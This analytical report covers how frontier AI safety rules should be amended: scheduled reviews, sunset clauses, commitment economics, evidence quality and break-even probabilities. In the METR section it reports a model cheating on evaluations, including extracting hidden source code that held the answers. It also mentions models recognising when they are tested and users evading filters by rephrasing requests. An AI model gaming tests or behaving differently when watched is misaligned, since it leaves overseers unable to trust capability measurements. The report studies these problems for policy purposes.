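All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from the people who decide whether to change the rule. Someone outside the agency usually imposed the programme, in the cases where McCray and colleagues trace its origin. Agencies gave them some reasonable objections: enforcing a rule that might soon be softer can seem unfair, frequent changes look like weakness, and a budget that barely covers new rules leaves nothing for old ones. But nobody has much reason to pay for research on a rule that nobody plans to reconsider. A fixed review date creates demand for evidence, which is an advantage even when the review changes nothing.

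A scheduled review also needs a budget. A panel of scientists used to revise the recommended daily amounts of nutrients about every five years. When its core funding ended in 1995, it had to find sponsors for each review separately, and the regular cycle stopped.

### Five ways to reopen a rule

Planned adaptation can use several instruments, and one way to compare them is to ask what happens if everybody neglects them.

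| Instrument | What it does | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Obliges the rule-maker to reconsider the rule by a set date | The old rule stays |
| Trigger | Obliges it to reconsider when a named event occurs | The old rule stays |
| Sunset clause | Ends the rule on a set date unless the rule-maker renews it | The rule lapses |
| Delegated technical update | Lets a named body change specified details | The old details stay |
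| Escape clause | Permits departures under stated conditions | The rule applies in full |

Scheduled reviews are good at catching slow changes that nobody would report as an event. They usually fail by running late, as at the EPA, or by becoming a formality. One remedy, suggested by the lawsuits, is to let outsiders force an overdue review, but company frameworks rarely give them that power. The interval is also hard to choose. Five years may suit air pollution rules but would be far too long for frontier AI.

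Triggers respond faster than scheduled reviews because they depend on events. The US National Transportation Safety Board treats every civil aviation accident as a trigger for an investigation, and keeps investigators ready to leave at short notice. A trigger fails when nobody notices the event, or when the only people who notice would rather not report it. This is a serious problem in AI, since most of the relevant events happen on developers' own computers. Letting outsiders start a review also helps. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, anyone with an interest in a US federal rule can petition the agency to amend it, and the agency can't refuse without explaining why.

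Pistillo suggests that safety cases could also trigger amendments. A developer would write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, at several points in the system's development and revise its framework in light of each one. For instance, if a safety case had to rely on an assumption missing from the framework, the framework would probably need changing.

With a sunset clause, whoever wants to keep a rule has to make the case for it again. This suits emergency rules adopted on thin evidence, but it works badly for lasting safeguards because opponents can end them just by delaying renewal. The ban on certain semi-automatic weapons that the US Congress passed in 1994 lapsed ten years later without a vote to repeal it. Renewal can also become so routine that nobody re-examines the rule. For frontier AI rules, a sunset clause is often more useful on the relaxation of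 a safeguard than on the safeguard itself. For example, a developer could get permission to try a weaker filter for six months, after which the old filter would return unless the evidence supported the weaker one.

Delegating technical updates lets people who understand the details revise them without the rule-maker having to reopen everything else. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission change the amount of computing power above which a model faces extra duties. Pistillo proposes that standards bodies draw up a shared list of precursory capabilities, the simpler abilities that make up a more dangerous one, and that companies adopt the list by reference in their frameworks. A company then couldn't quietly weaken its own definitions. But standards bodies can be slow, and a detail that seems technical may contain a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The rule-maker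 can limit the second problem by stating what every update must preserve, such as the 90% in the filter example.

An escape clause relieves the pressure to rewrite a whole rule because of one unusual case. It fails if its conditions are vague, or if the person who wants the exception also decides whether the conditions are met. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when such a clause is worth having, starting with why anyone should restrict their own future choices.

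### Why good plans come undone

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the best policy to announce may not be the best one to carry out later. Economists call this the time-consistency problem, and the two shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for this work. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But once houses are there, defending them is worth the money, and people build because they foresee this.

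The same thing can happen to a safety rule. The safeguard from the four-cell test prevented $100 million of expected harm and delayed a launch at a cost of $50 million. Suppose customers expect the developer to drop the safeguard, so they sign contracts that depend on the launch date. The delay now costs $120 million, and dropping the safeguard has become the better choice. If the customers had expected the developer to keep the rule, they wouldn't have signed, and the delay would still cost $50 million.

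The test would approve this amendment because only the circumstances have changed, but they changed because people expected the developer to give way. Anyone judging an amendment justified by higher costs should therefore ask whether those costs would exist if everyone had expected the rule to hold. If a developer promised customers a launch date before its safeguards were ready, it shouldn't be able to cite that promise as a reason for weakening the safeguards.

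A rule-maker can commit to a rule without making it rigid. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* notes that a rule can either prescribe the same action in all circumstances or set out in advance how the policy-maker will respond to different ones. For example, a government could refuse all flood relief, or it could promise relief only for houses built before the rule. A rule-maker would never have to choose between commitment and flexibility if it could list every situation that might arise and outsiders could check which one had arisen. It becomes difficult to have both when only the party tempted to break the rule knows the facts.

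### A minimum with discretion above it

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study somebody who learns privately and is tempted at the same time. Their main example is saving. A person will divide her income between spending now, c, and saving, k. Beforehand, she wants to maximise the expected value of

θU(c) + W(k)

where U and W are the values of spending and saving, and θ is how much she turns out to need the money now. When the time comes, she learns θ, which nobody else can verify. But she then maximises θU(c) + βW(k), where β is below 1 because she undervalues saving when she has the chance to spend. The lower β is, the stronger the temptation. Her only defence is to remove some of her options in advance. If she removes too few, she will overspend, and if she removes too many, she won't be able to respond to a real emergency.

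A developer's position can be similar. Suppose a filter costs a developer and its users $40 million a year. There is a 50% chance that the filter is still needed, and only the developer will learn whether it is. Removing the filter causes $100 million of expected harm if it is needed and $10 million if it isn't. The ideal policy is to keep the filter only if it is needed, which costs $25 million on average.

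Now suppose that, with a launch approaching, the developer counts only 30% of the harm. Removal then seems to cost it either $30 million or $3 million. Both are less than the $40 million cost of keeping the filter, so it removes the filter whatever it has learned, at an actual average cost of $55 million. A fixed rule to keep the filter would cost $40 million, which is wasteful half the time but still better than discretion. If the developer counted 50% of the harm instead, it would keep a filter that was needed and remove one that wasn't, so it would be best to leave the decision to the developer. In this example, discretion becomes better than the fixed rule once the developer counts more than 40% of the harm. So whether to trust the developer with the decision depends on how strong the temptation is compared with how much the facts might vary.

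Most safeguards come in degrees, which allows for a compromise. Amador and colleagues prove that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, as long as the need for money has an upper limit. A simplified version for safeguards shows why. Suppose the right number of staff to monitor a model for misuse is equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200. Only the developer will learn the right number, and it will then want 20 fewer. Suppose also that the loss grows with the square of the error, so that being 40 people short is four times as bad as being 20 short.

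If the rule fixes the number at 150, the average loss is about 833. If the developer chooses freely, the number is always 20 too low and the loss is 400. If the rule lets the developer choose any number from 120 up, the average loss falls to about 293, and no other minimum gives a lower average.

The right number of staff is never below 100, so a request for fewer can't be honest, and the rule-maker loses nothing by refusing it. But the best minimum is higher, at 120. It restricts the developer whenever the right number is below 140, and in those cases the right number is 120 on average. A lower minimum would leave too few staff on average in the cases where it applied, and a higher one would require too many. When the right number is above 140, the developer still hires 20 too few. The rule-maker accepts this shortfall in order to use what the developer knows.

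The best minimum rises as the temptation gets stronger. Whether the rule-maker needs anything besides a minimum depends on how likely the different situations are. Amador and colleagues show that a minimum alone is best if and only if

F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

never falls as θ rises towards the level at which the minimum takes effect. F(θ) is the probability that the need is θ or less, and f(θ) is its density, which measures how common needs of about that size are. Roughly, the condition is that greater needs mustn't become rare too abruptly. If β is 0.5, a 1% increase in θ can reduce the density by at most about 3%. When temptation is mild, almost any distribution meets the condition. When the condition fails, the rule-maker can do better by also forbidding some of the choices in the middle.

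Amador and colleagues show that the same mathematics applies to people who aren't weak-willed but ignore some of the benefits to others. This is arguably the better comparison for AI. Most of the victims of a biological weapon would be outsiders, so a developer might undercount the harm even when it has no launch coming up. Its earlier judgment would then be no better than its later one, so somebody else would have to set the minimum.

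### Requiring proof for an exception

Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, add the option of verification. In their model, a better-informed agent wants to go further than the person in charge would like, and that person can pay to verify what the agent knows. If verification is cheap enough, the best arrangement is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent chooses freely up to the threshold, but to go beyond it he must ask for verification, and he then gets whatever the verified facts justify. For a safeguard, the threshold would be a minimum, and the developer would need verified evidence to go below it.

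In the filter example, suppose the rule requires the filter unless an outside reviewer confirms that it is no longer needed. If a review costs $8 million, the developer asks for one only when it knows it will pass. The average cost is then half of $40 million plus half of $18 million, or $29 million. This is much less than the $40 million under the fixed rule and close to the ideal of $25 million. The escape clause is worth having as long as a review costs less than $30 million.

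Trade agreements already work like this. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how members of the World Trade Organization can set any tariff below an agreed cap, but must verify that circumstances justify exceeding it.

When verification is more expensive, Halac and Yared find that it can be better to require it only for intermediate requests. Presumably an agent whose situation is only moderately unusual wouldn't want an extreme action, so an extreme request is believable without verification. Safety rules shouldn't follow this approach, because it would let a developer skip the check by asking to remove every safeguard at once. The result also requires that the person in charge can commit to inefficient outcomes after deciding whether to verify. If she can't, a simple threshold with an escape clause is always best.

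Inspectors also have to keep their own commitments. If the threat of inspection makes everyone honest, inspections can seem like a waste of money, but people stop being honest once inspections stop. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, finds that an inspector who can fully commit to a policy should check intermediate cases at random and reward those found to have told the truth. A regulator could do the same with developers' claims if it had a protected budget for inspections.

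### Where AI developers don't fit the models

The most doubtful assumption is that the agent knows the facts. Developers often can't tell whether a safeguard is still needed, and finding out is expensive. Ball and Gao (2024) study an agent who must pay for information. They find that it can help to forbid the choice he would make without information, along with those close to it, because he then does worse by staying uninformed. A safety rule could do something similar by treating any model its developer hasn't tested as if it had crossed the threshold. The developer would then have to run the test or accept the full safeguards, and couldn't settle for a few cheap precautions.

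Verification may be impossible no matter how much is spent on it. The trade and savings examples involve facts that can be discovered, but outside reviewers with full access can still disagree with an AI developer about whether a model has crossed a threshold, as METR and Anthropic have about automated research. An escape clause that requires proof then either rules out exceptions or favors whoever argues better, depending on who has to provide the proof.

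The models also assume that a forbidden option is really unavailable, as when a saver puts her money in an account that she can't open until next year. A company that can amend its own framework can't bind itself this way through the framework alone. Its minimum is binding only to the extent that a law, a contract or an independent body holds the company to it.

The model of saving leaves out payments that depend on what the person chooses, but governments can use fines and liability. Amador and colleagues acknowledge that taxes are the more usual remedy for harm to others. If a developer had to pay for the harm it caused, it would have less reason to undercount that harm, and the minimum could be lower. This wouldn't work for the largest catastrophes, because no company could pay for them.

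Finally, whoever sets the minimum has to know roughly how strong the temptation will be and what situations could arise. People often misjudge these things even in their own lives. In *When Commitment Fails*, John presents evidence that people frequently choose the wrong commitments, and argues that these can do harm. A developer that underestimates the pressure it will face may adopt a rule that is strict enough to be burdensome but too weak to withstand that pressure. Situations that nobody listed might also arise, such as a pandemic in which a model with fewer restrictions would save many lives. If there is no limit on how strong the reasons for an exception can be, the best arrangement no longer always includes a minimum. That is a good argument for an escape clause, and for planning to revise the minimum itself.

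### Two speeds of change in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combines several of these instruments. McCray and colleagues mention it as an international example of planned adaptation. Under Article 6, the member countries must assess their controls at least every four years. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of experts to advise them on the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, but the countries make the decisions.

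Countries can then change the rules in two ways, one faster than the other. To change the timetable for cutting a chemical the treaty already covers, they can make an adjustment. They try to reach consensus first. If they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after formal notice, and it binds every member without ratification, even those that voted against it. To add a new chemical, they need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

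The countries used both procedures at a meeting in London in June 1990. By the end of the decade, the original treaty would only have halved the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans. The countries adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and the change took effect in March 1991. At the same meeting, they agreed on an amendment to cover more chemicals, including the solvent carbon tetrachloride. It took effect in August 1992, and only for countries that had ratified it. In late 1992 they adjusted the treaty again, bringing the CFC deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

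The fast procedure is legitimate because every country accepted it when it joined and it covers only specified matters. Under a frontier AI rule, a technical body could similarly update the tests for a known danger or the required strength of a filter. Adding or removing a whole category of risk would need the slower approval of whoever adopted the rule.

The comparison has limits. Scientists could measure both the chemicals in the atmosphere and the thinning of the ozone layer, whereas nobody has an equally good measure of how close an AI model is to causing a catastrophe. An ozone adjustment also needed the agreement of many governments with different interests, so no single government could easily weaken the timetable for its own convenience. A company that amends its own framework has no such check, so a fast procedure would let it loosen its rules as quickly as it tightens them. It could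 guard against this by using the fast procedure only for changes that maintain or increase protection, and the slow one for all others.

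## What counts as new evidence about a frontier AI rule

A rule-maker can say in advance which observations would undermine a rule, but the findings it actually gets are usually less clear than the ones it imagined. To judge them, it needs to know what a study could have found as well as what it did find. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its filter has a serious weakness, and testers then look for one and find nothing. If they would have found a real weakness 80% of the time, they would have missed it 20% of the time, and the developer's new estimate should be

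0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

If they would have found it only 20% of the time, the same clean result should lower the estimate only to 44%.

### The kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence come up most often in arguments about frontier AI rules, and they go out of date at very different speeds.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show about a rule | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
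| Capability evaluation | Whether a model can do what a threshold describes | When a new model appears, or someone finds a better way to use the old one |
| Controlled trial with people | Whether access to a model changes what people manage to do | When models or users improve, often before the results come out |
| Incident or near miss | That a kind of failure can happen in practice | Slowly as proof that it can happen, quickly as a guide to how often |
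| Safeguard test | Whether particular attacks get past a safeguard | As soon as someone invents a better attack |
| Forecast or expert judgement | What may happen before anyone can observe it | When better data arrive or the predicted date passes |

Most thresholds depend on capability evaluations, which are relatively quick to run. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in pre-release tests and how useful or dangerous they turn out to be. For example, one AI system placed in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high-school students but solved none of the challenges in a professional one. Evaluations can also understate a model's abilities. Outside researchers have reportedly got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had shown, by giving the models better tools, and models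 have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them. A failed test is weaker grounds for loosening a rule than a pass is for tightening it, because a model that fails may only have lacked the right tools, while one that passes has the ability unless it cheated or had seen the answers in training.

Trials with people measure what users can do with the information a model gives them, which evaluations of the model alone leave out. But researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, and Bengio and colleagues note that even studying whether a model helps people make one could breach national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore use safer tasks that resemble the dangerous one, and readers have to judge how closely they resemble it.

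A single incident can prove that a failure is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often the failure happens. A rise in reported cyberattacks may be due to AI, better detection, or something unrelated, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the available reports. Companies also control much of the information about incidents. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, sometimes threatened its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) complain in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft never published a report on the cause.

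People misread a lack of incidents even more easily. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth, in 1986. A shuttle that failed on one launch in ten would still succeed nine times in a row 39% of the time. With rarer harms, a clean record is almost no evidence of safety. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 98% if the yearly probability of one is 0.2%, and 99% if it is 0.08%. Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help anyone choose between these two estimates, even though that choice decided whether to keep the safeguard in the four-cell test. Near misses are more informative because they happen more often, but only if somebody records them.

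Safeguard tests have the same asymmetry as capability evaluations. Getting past a filter proves that it can be done, but a failed attempt shows only that the tester's methods didn't work in the time she spent. Bengio and colleagues report that harmful outputs have become harder to obtain, but that users still sometimes get them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. A test of a filter also can't show whether attackers need to get past it. If they can download an equally capable model and run it on their own computers, even a very good filter may prevent little harm.

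Rules about models that don't exist yet have to rest partly on forecasts. Experts often disagree too much for their average to be useful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that some experts think risks such as AI-enabled biological attacks are decades away, while others think AI could harm whole societies within months. A forecast is most useful when it is specific enough to check later, because the forecaster's record then becomes evidence too.

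### What to ask about a new finding

Anyone who cites a finding to support an amendment should first show that it is new to the rule-maker. A developer may have known a result for months before publishing it, and a rule may already allow for what a study found. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Another test with the same result is no reason for these developers to change their rules, because they wrote those rules for cases where the risk can't be ruled out.

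The finding must also bear on an assumption behind the rule. Evidence that a model has become much better at writing code is irrelevant to whether a biology filter works, even if that evidence is new and reliable.

How much a finding should count also depends on who produced it and whether they would have published the opposite result. Companies have reasons not to look for bad news. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may later help an opponent in court. A developer's own result deserves more trust if the developer announced the method beforehand, and more still if an independent group has checked the result. That group needs access to the model and the raw results, because it can't catch a badly run test by reading only the developer's report. It also needs the freedom to publish its conclusions.

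Finally, a finding about last year's model may not hold for the models that the rule now covers. This is a bigger problem when the finding was that a model couldn't do something dangerous, because newer models might be able to. If the old model could already do it, newer ones probably can too.

### A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether large language models (LLMs) help novices with the kind of laboratory work that worries biosecurity experts. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques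 or told them which materials to use.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The main measure was how many people in each group completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

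A developer that wanted to remove its biology filter could quote these figures accurately. Under the example plan in the previous section, a result like this would have led the board to review the filter. The trial is good enough evidence to justify that review, but not to justify removing the filter, particularly from later models.

One reason is the trial's size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial like this would therefore show no significant benefit about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and at least 95% of the time if AI made no difference. So a rule-maker who had thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling only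 from 50% to about 40%. The exact counts lower it somewhat further, because the group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure.

But people with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% of them managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of the others. They were also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked within the tasks. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

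These data are compatible with AI slightly hindering users and with AI more than doubling their chance of success. They make a fivefold or tenfold effect unlikely for these models and users, but a developer that added a filter because it couldn't rule out meaningful help still can't rule it out. The figure of 1.4 is also weak support for a stricter rule, because the researchers chose that analysis after seeing that the planned ones had too few successes to work with.

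The trial's age is a bigger problem. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Those models often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and materials, which made the DNA task harder. Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools designed for biology make far fewer such errors. Users may also improve. Two-fifths of the group with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and all the participants had only four hours of training in using AI. The researchers warn that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case.

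The trial could also have overstated what novices can do. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones. So even a large benefit from AI wouldn't have proved that a novice could make a weapon with its help.

The trial's organisers and funders are less of a worry. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents AI developers. The Forum and another funder each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

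The trial is more useful as a check on other kinds of evidence. The o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, yet participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A developer that relied only on the virology test would have overestimated how much the model helped beginners. Specialists and experienced forecasters also overestimated the benefit of AI. They predicted that 12% of the people without it and 27% of those with it would succeed, but far fewer did in either group, and the predicted gap didn't appear.

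To support removing the filter, a trial would need to be larger and use the models the rule now covers. The developer would also need to decide beforehand how much help it would tolerate. If it could accept a model that made novices up to 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the whole interval would have to lie below 1.5. A trigger that refers to novices doing "about as well" doesn't set this limit, and a trial can meet it just by being too small to detect a difference.

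### When the scoring decides the result

METR measures how capable AI models are at software work by estimating their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

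| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks of a certain length. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, which is below the 50% threshold, so tasks of that length are beyond its horizon. If the testers discard the five cheating attempts, the rate is three out of five, or 60%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%. Under either of these two methods, tasks of that length are within its horizon.

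The effect is largest for long tasks because METR has few of them. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take a person 16 hours or more, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. If a rule required a review at 40 hours, the model would trigger the review under two of the scoring methods but not under the standard one.

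None of the methods is right for every rule. If a threshold concerns whether AI can do a researcher's job, counting a cheat as a success is misleading because the model hasn't done the work, but counting it as a failure may be misleading too, because the model might have solved the task without cheating. For a rule about hacking or loss of control, the model's ability to break out of the test's constraints may be the most relevant result the test could produce. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

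METR chose its standard method before it tested this model, so it can't have picked the method to get a low figure. But under a rule that used this method, a model that cheated more would appear less capable and so need fewer safeguards. A rule-maker could avoid this by treating frequent cheating as a reason for review, whatever the model's time horizon.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model wasn't far beyond other models at software and research, and that it didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which is least reliable when a model departs from it. The judgement may well be correct, but a developer that cited it in support of an amendment would be relying on expert opinion rather than a measurement.

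The check was also not fully independent. OpenAI had the right to review the report and could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Anyone using such a figure should publish the result under each reasonable scoring method and check whether the amendment is still justified under all of them. Settling the scoring before anyone can see which answer it favours is even better. Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original after the biology trial had ended, but before they learned which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the change to favour either group.

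Even a clear measurement would soon have been out of date. METR had earlier estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Under the strictest scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon is about four times as long, though the intervals around the two estimates overlap slightly. A threshold based on the older estimate would already have needed review.

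### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Researchers disagree about what to do about AI rules when the evidence is poor. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt measures that commit them heavily. It also calls for research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what existing tools such as search engines already make possible. The biology trial measured something close to this by comparing AI with the internet.

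Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are much easier to measure than others, and nobody can have data on a kind of disaster that hasn't happened yet. Demands for more evidence have also been used to delay action. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of action on climate change later made similar arguments. Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen authors of the article they are answering had undisclosed ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. A note added to that article in October 2024 acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name them. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the article's argument wrong.

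The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning the release of certain models. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, for example by requiring them to report incidents or let outsiders assess risks. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures, including registering models with the government and protecting whistleblowers, and say they are generally much less burdensome than substantive rules. That is probably true, but collecting evidence is still a burden, as Anthropic found with its three-month testing deadline.

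Bommasani was also one of the lead writers of the California report. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for it in September 2024, when he vetoed an AI safety bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Because the science of evaluating AI is immature, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues count historical comparisons, modelling and simulation as evidence, as well as observed harms. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. They also recommend measures to produce evidence, much like those that Casper and colleagues want, such as outside assessment and a system for reporting harmful events. They found that the evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had grown between their draft in March 2025 and the final version in June.

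So the two sides largely agree on gathering evidence but differ over how strong it must be before a government restricts developers. The strength needed depends partly on how much harm waiting could cause.

Most of this argument is about whether to create new rules, where demanding strong evidence delays the rule. Once a rule exists, demanding strong evidence before any change protects it. Someone who wants proof of harm before tightening a safeguard, but would loosen it after one small trial that found no significant effect, is applying a high standard of evidence in only one direction. That may be justified, but only by the consequences of being wrong in each direction.

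Mistakes in loosening rules can be harder to detect when the rules concern process rather than substance. If a developer weakens a filter and more people misuse the model, its monitoring may reveal the mistake. But if the developer stops monitoring, it may never find out about misuse, and the lack of reports could later look like evidence that monitoring was unnecessary.

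## How much evidence is enough to tighten or loosen a rule

How much evidence an amendment needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a safeguard imposes little burden and the harm it might prevent is enormous, a rule-maker can reasonably adopt it on weak evidence and should want strong evidence before dropping it. If the burden is heavy and the harm is modest, the reverse is true.

### The break-even probability

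Let p be the probability that the harm will happen without the safeguard, L the size of the harm, r the share of it that the safeguard would avert, and c the cost of the safeguard, including what users lose because of it. Without the safeguard, the expected harm is pL. With it, the expected harm falls to (1 − r)pL, but somebody has to pay c. The safeguard is worth having if

c + (1 − r)pL < pL

which simplifies to prL > c. The two sides are equal at the break-even probability:

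p* = c/(rL)

The safeguard in the four-cell test cost $50 million and averted half of a $100 billion harm, so p* is $50 million divided by $50 billion, or 0.1%.

In this example, the safeguard is worth having even if the rule-maker is 99.8% sure that no harm will come. People often argue about AI rules as if the rule-maker had to believe that a model is probably dangerous before restricting it. Here, that would mean waiting for a probability of harm 500 times the break-even figure, which would make sense only if the safeguard cost $25 billion.

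Evidence about the safeguard can matter as much as evidence about the danger. If attackers adapt and r falls from 0.5 to 0.2, as in the earlier example, the break-even probability rises to 0.25%.

### The band in which the rule should stay as it is

Changing a rule also has a cost. Engineers have to rebuild systems, staff have to learn new procedures, and outsiders have to work out what the rule now requires. Call this cost k, and suppose it is $25 million whether the rule-maker is adding the safeguard or removing it. Adding it is worthwhile only if its net benefit, prL − c, is greater than k. Removing it is worthwhile only if the net saving, c − prL, is greater than k. This gives two limits:

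tighten if p is above (c + k)/(rL) = $75 million / $50 billion = 0.15%

loosen if p is below (c − k)/(rL) = $25 million / $50 billion = 0.05%

Between these limits, the rule-maker should keep the current rule, whatever it requires. Two developers with the same evidence and values could therefore both be right to have different rules when the estimated risk is 0.1%, because one of them had already adopted the safeguard when the risk looked higher.

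The width of the band depends on k. If changing the rule cost only $5 million, the limits would be 0.09% and 0.11%, and the rule-maker could respond to fairly small findings. If it cost $50 million, the lower limit would be zero, and no evidence would justify removing the safeguard. So a rule-maker that makes its amendment procedure slow and expensive raises the amount of evidence an amendment needs, perhaps without meaning to.

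### Three findings in a row

To use these limits, the rule-maker has to update its estimate of p after each finding. It can do this with the finding's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that finding if the harm will happen, divided by the probability of getting it if the harm won't. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. When probabilities are as small as these, multiplying the probability itself by the ratio gives almost the same answer.

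Suppose a rule-maker starts with an estimate of 0.05% and no safeguard. The findings below are invented.

| Finding | Likelihood ratio | New estimate of p | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model passes a test of dangerous ability | 4 | About 0.2% | Adopt the safeguard |
| In a trial, novices with the model do little better than others | 0.5 | About 0.1% | Keep it |
| A larger trial gives the same result | 0.4 | About 0.04% | Remove it |

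The first trial halves the estimate but doesn't justify an amendment, because 0.1% is inside the band. The larger trial justifies one only because the estimate was already fairly close to the limit. If the larger trial had come straight after the dangerous-ability test, it would have lowered the estimate from 0.2% to 0.08%, and the safeguard would have stayed.

The three ratios multiply to 0.8, so the final estimate is slightly below the one the rule-maker started with. If all three findings had arrived together, the rule-maker would never have adopted the safeguard and would have saved the $50 million it spent changing the rule twice. Adopting the safeguard wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the rule-maker couldn't have known what the trials would find.

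Multiplying ratios like this is valid only if the findings are independent. Two trials that share a flaw, such as participants who barely used the model, may together provide little more evidence than one.

Real findings are often weaker than the invented ones. The Boston biology trial would have lowered a 50% probability that AI doubles novices' odds of success to about 40%. If the catastrophe could happen only if AI does double those odds, p also falls by a fifth, from 0.1% to 0.08%, and the safeguard stays. Getting p just below 0.05% would take three such trials in a row, and the lower estimate would apply only to the models tested.

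### When an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten

Nobody knows the harm from an AI catastrophe to within a factor of two, so the table shows how the limits change if the harm is ten times smaller or larger than $100 billion.

| Size of the harm | Loosen below | Break-even | Tighten above | Effect of the three findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | The rule-maker never adopts the safeguard |
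| $100 billion | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.15% | It adopts the safeguard, keeps it, then removes it |
| $1 trillion | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.015% | It adopts the safeguard before the first finding and never removes it |

A tenfold disagreement about L, how bad the harm could be, therefore outweighs all three findings. Two people could accept every study and still disagree about the amendment, and more studies of what novices can do wouldn't resolve their disagreement. They would do better to argue openly about L.

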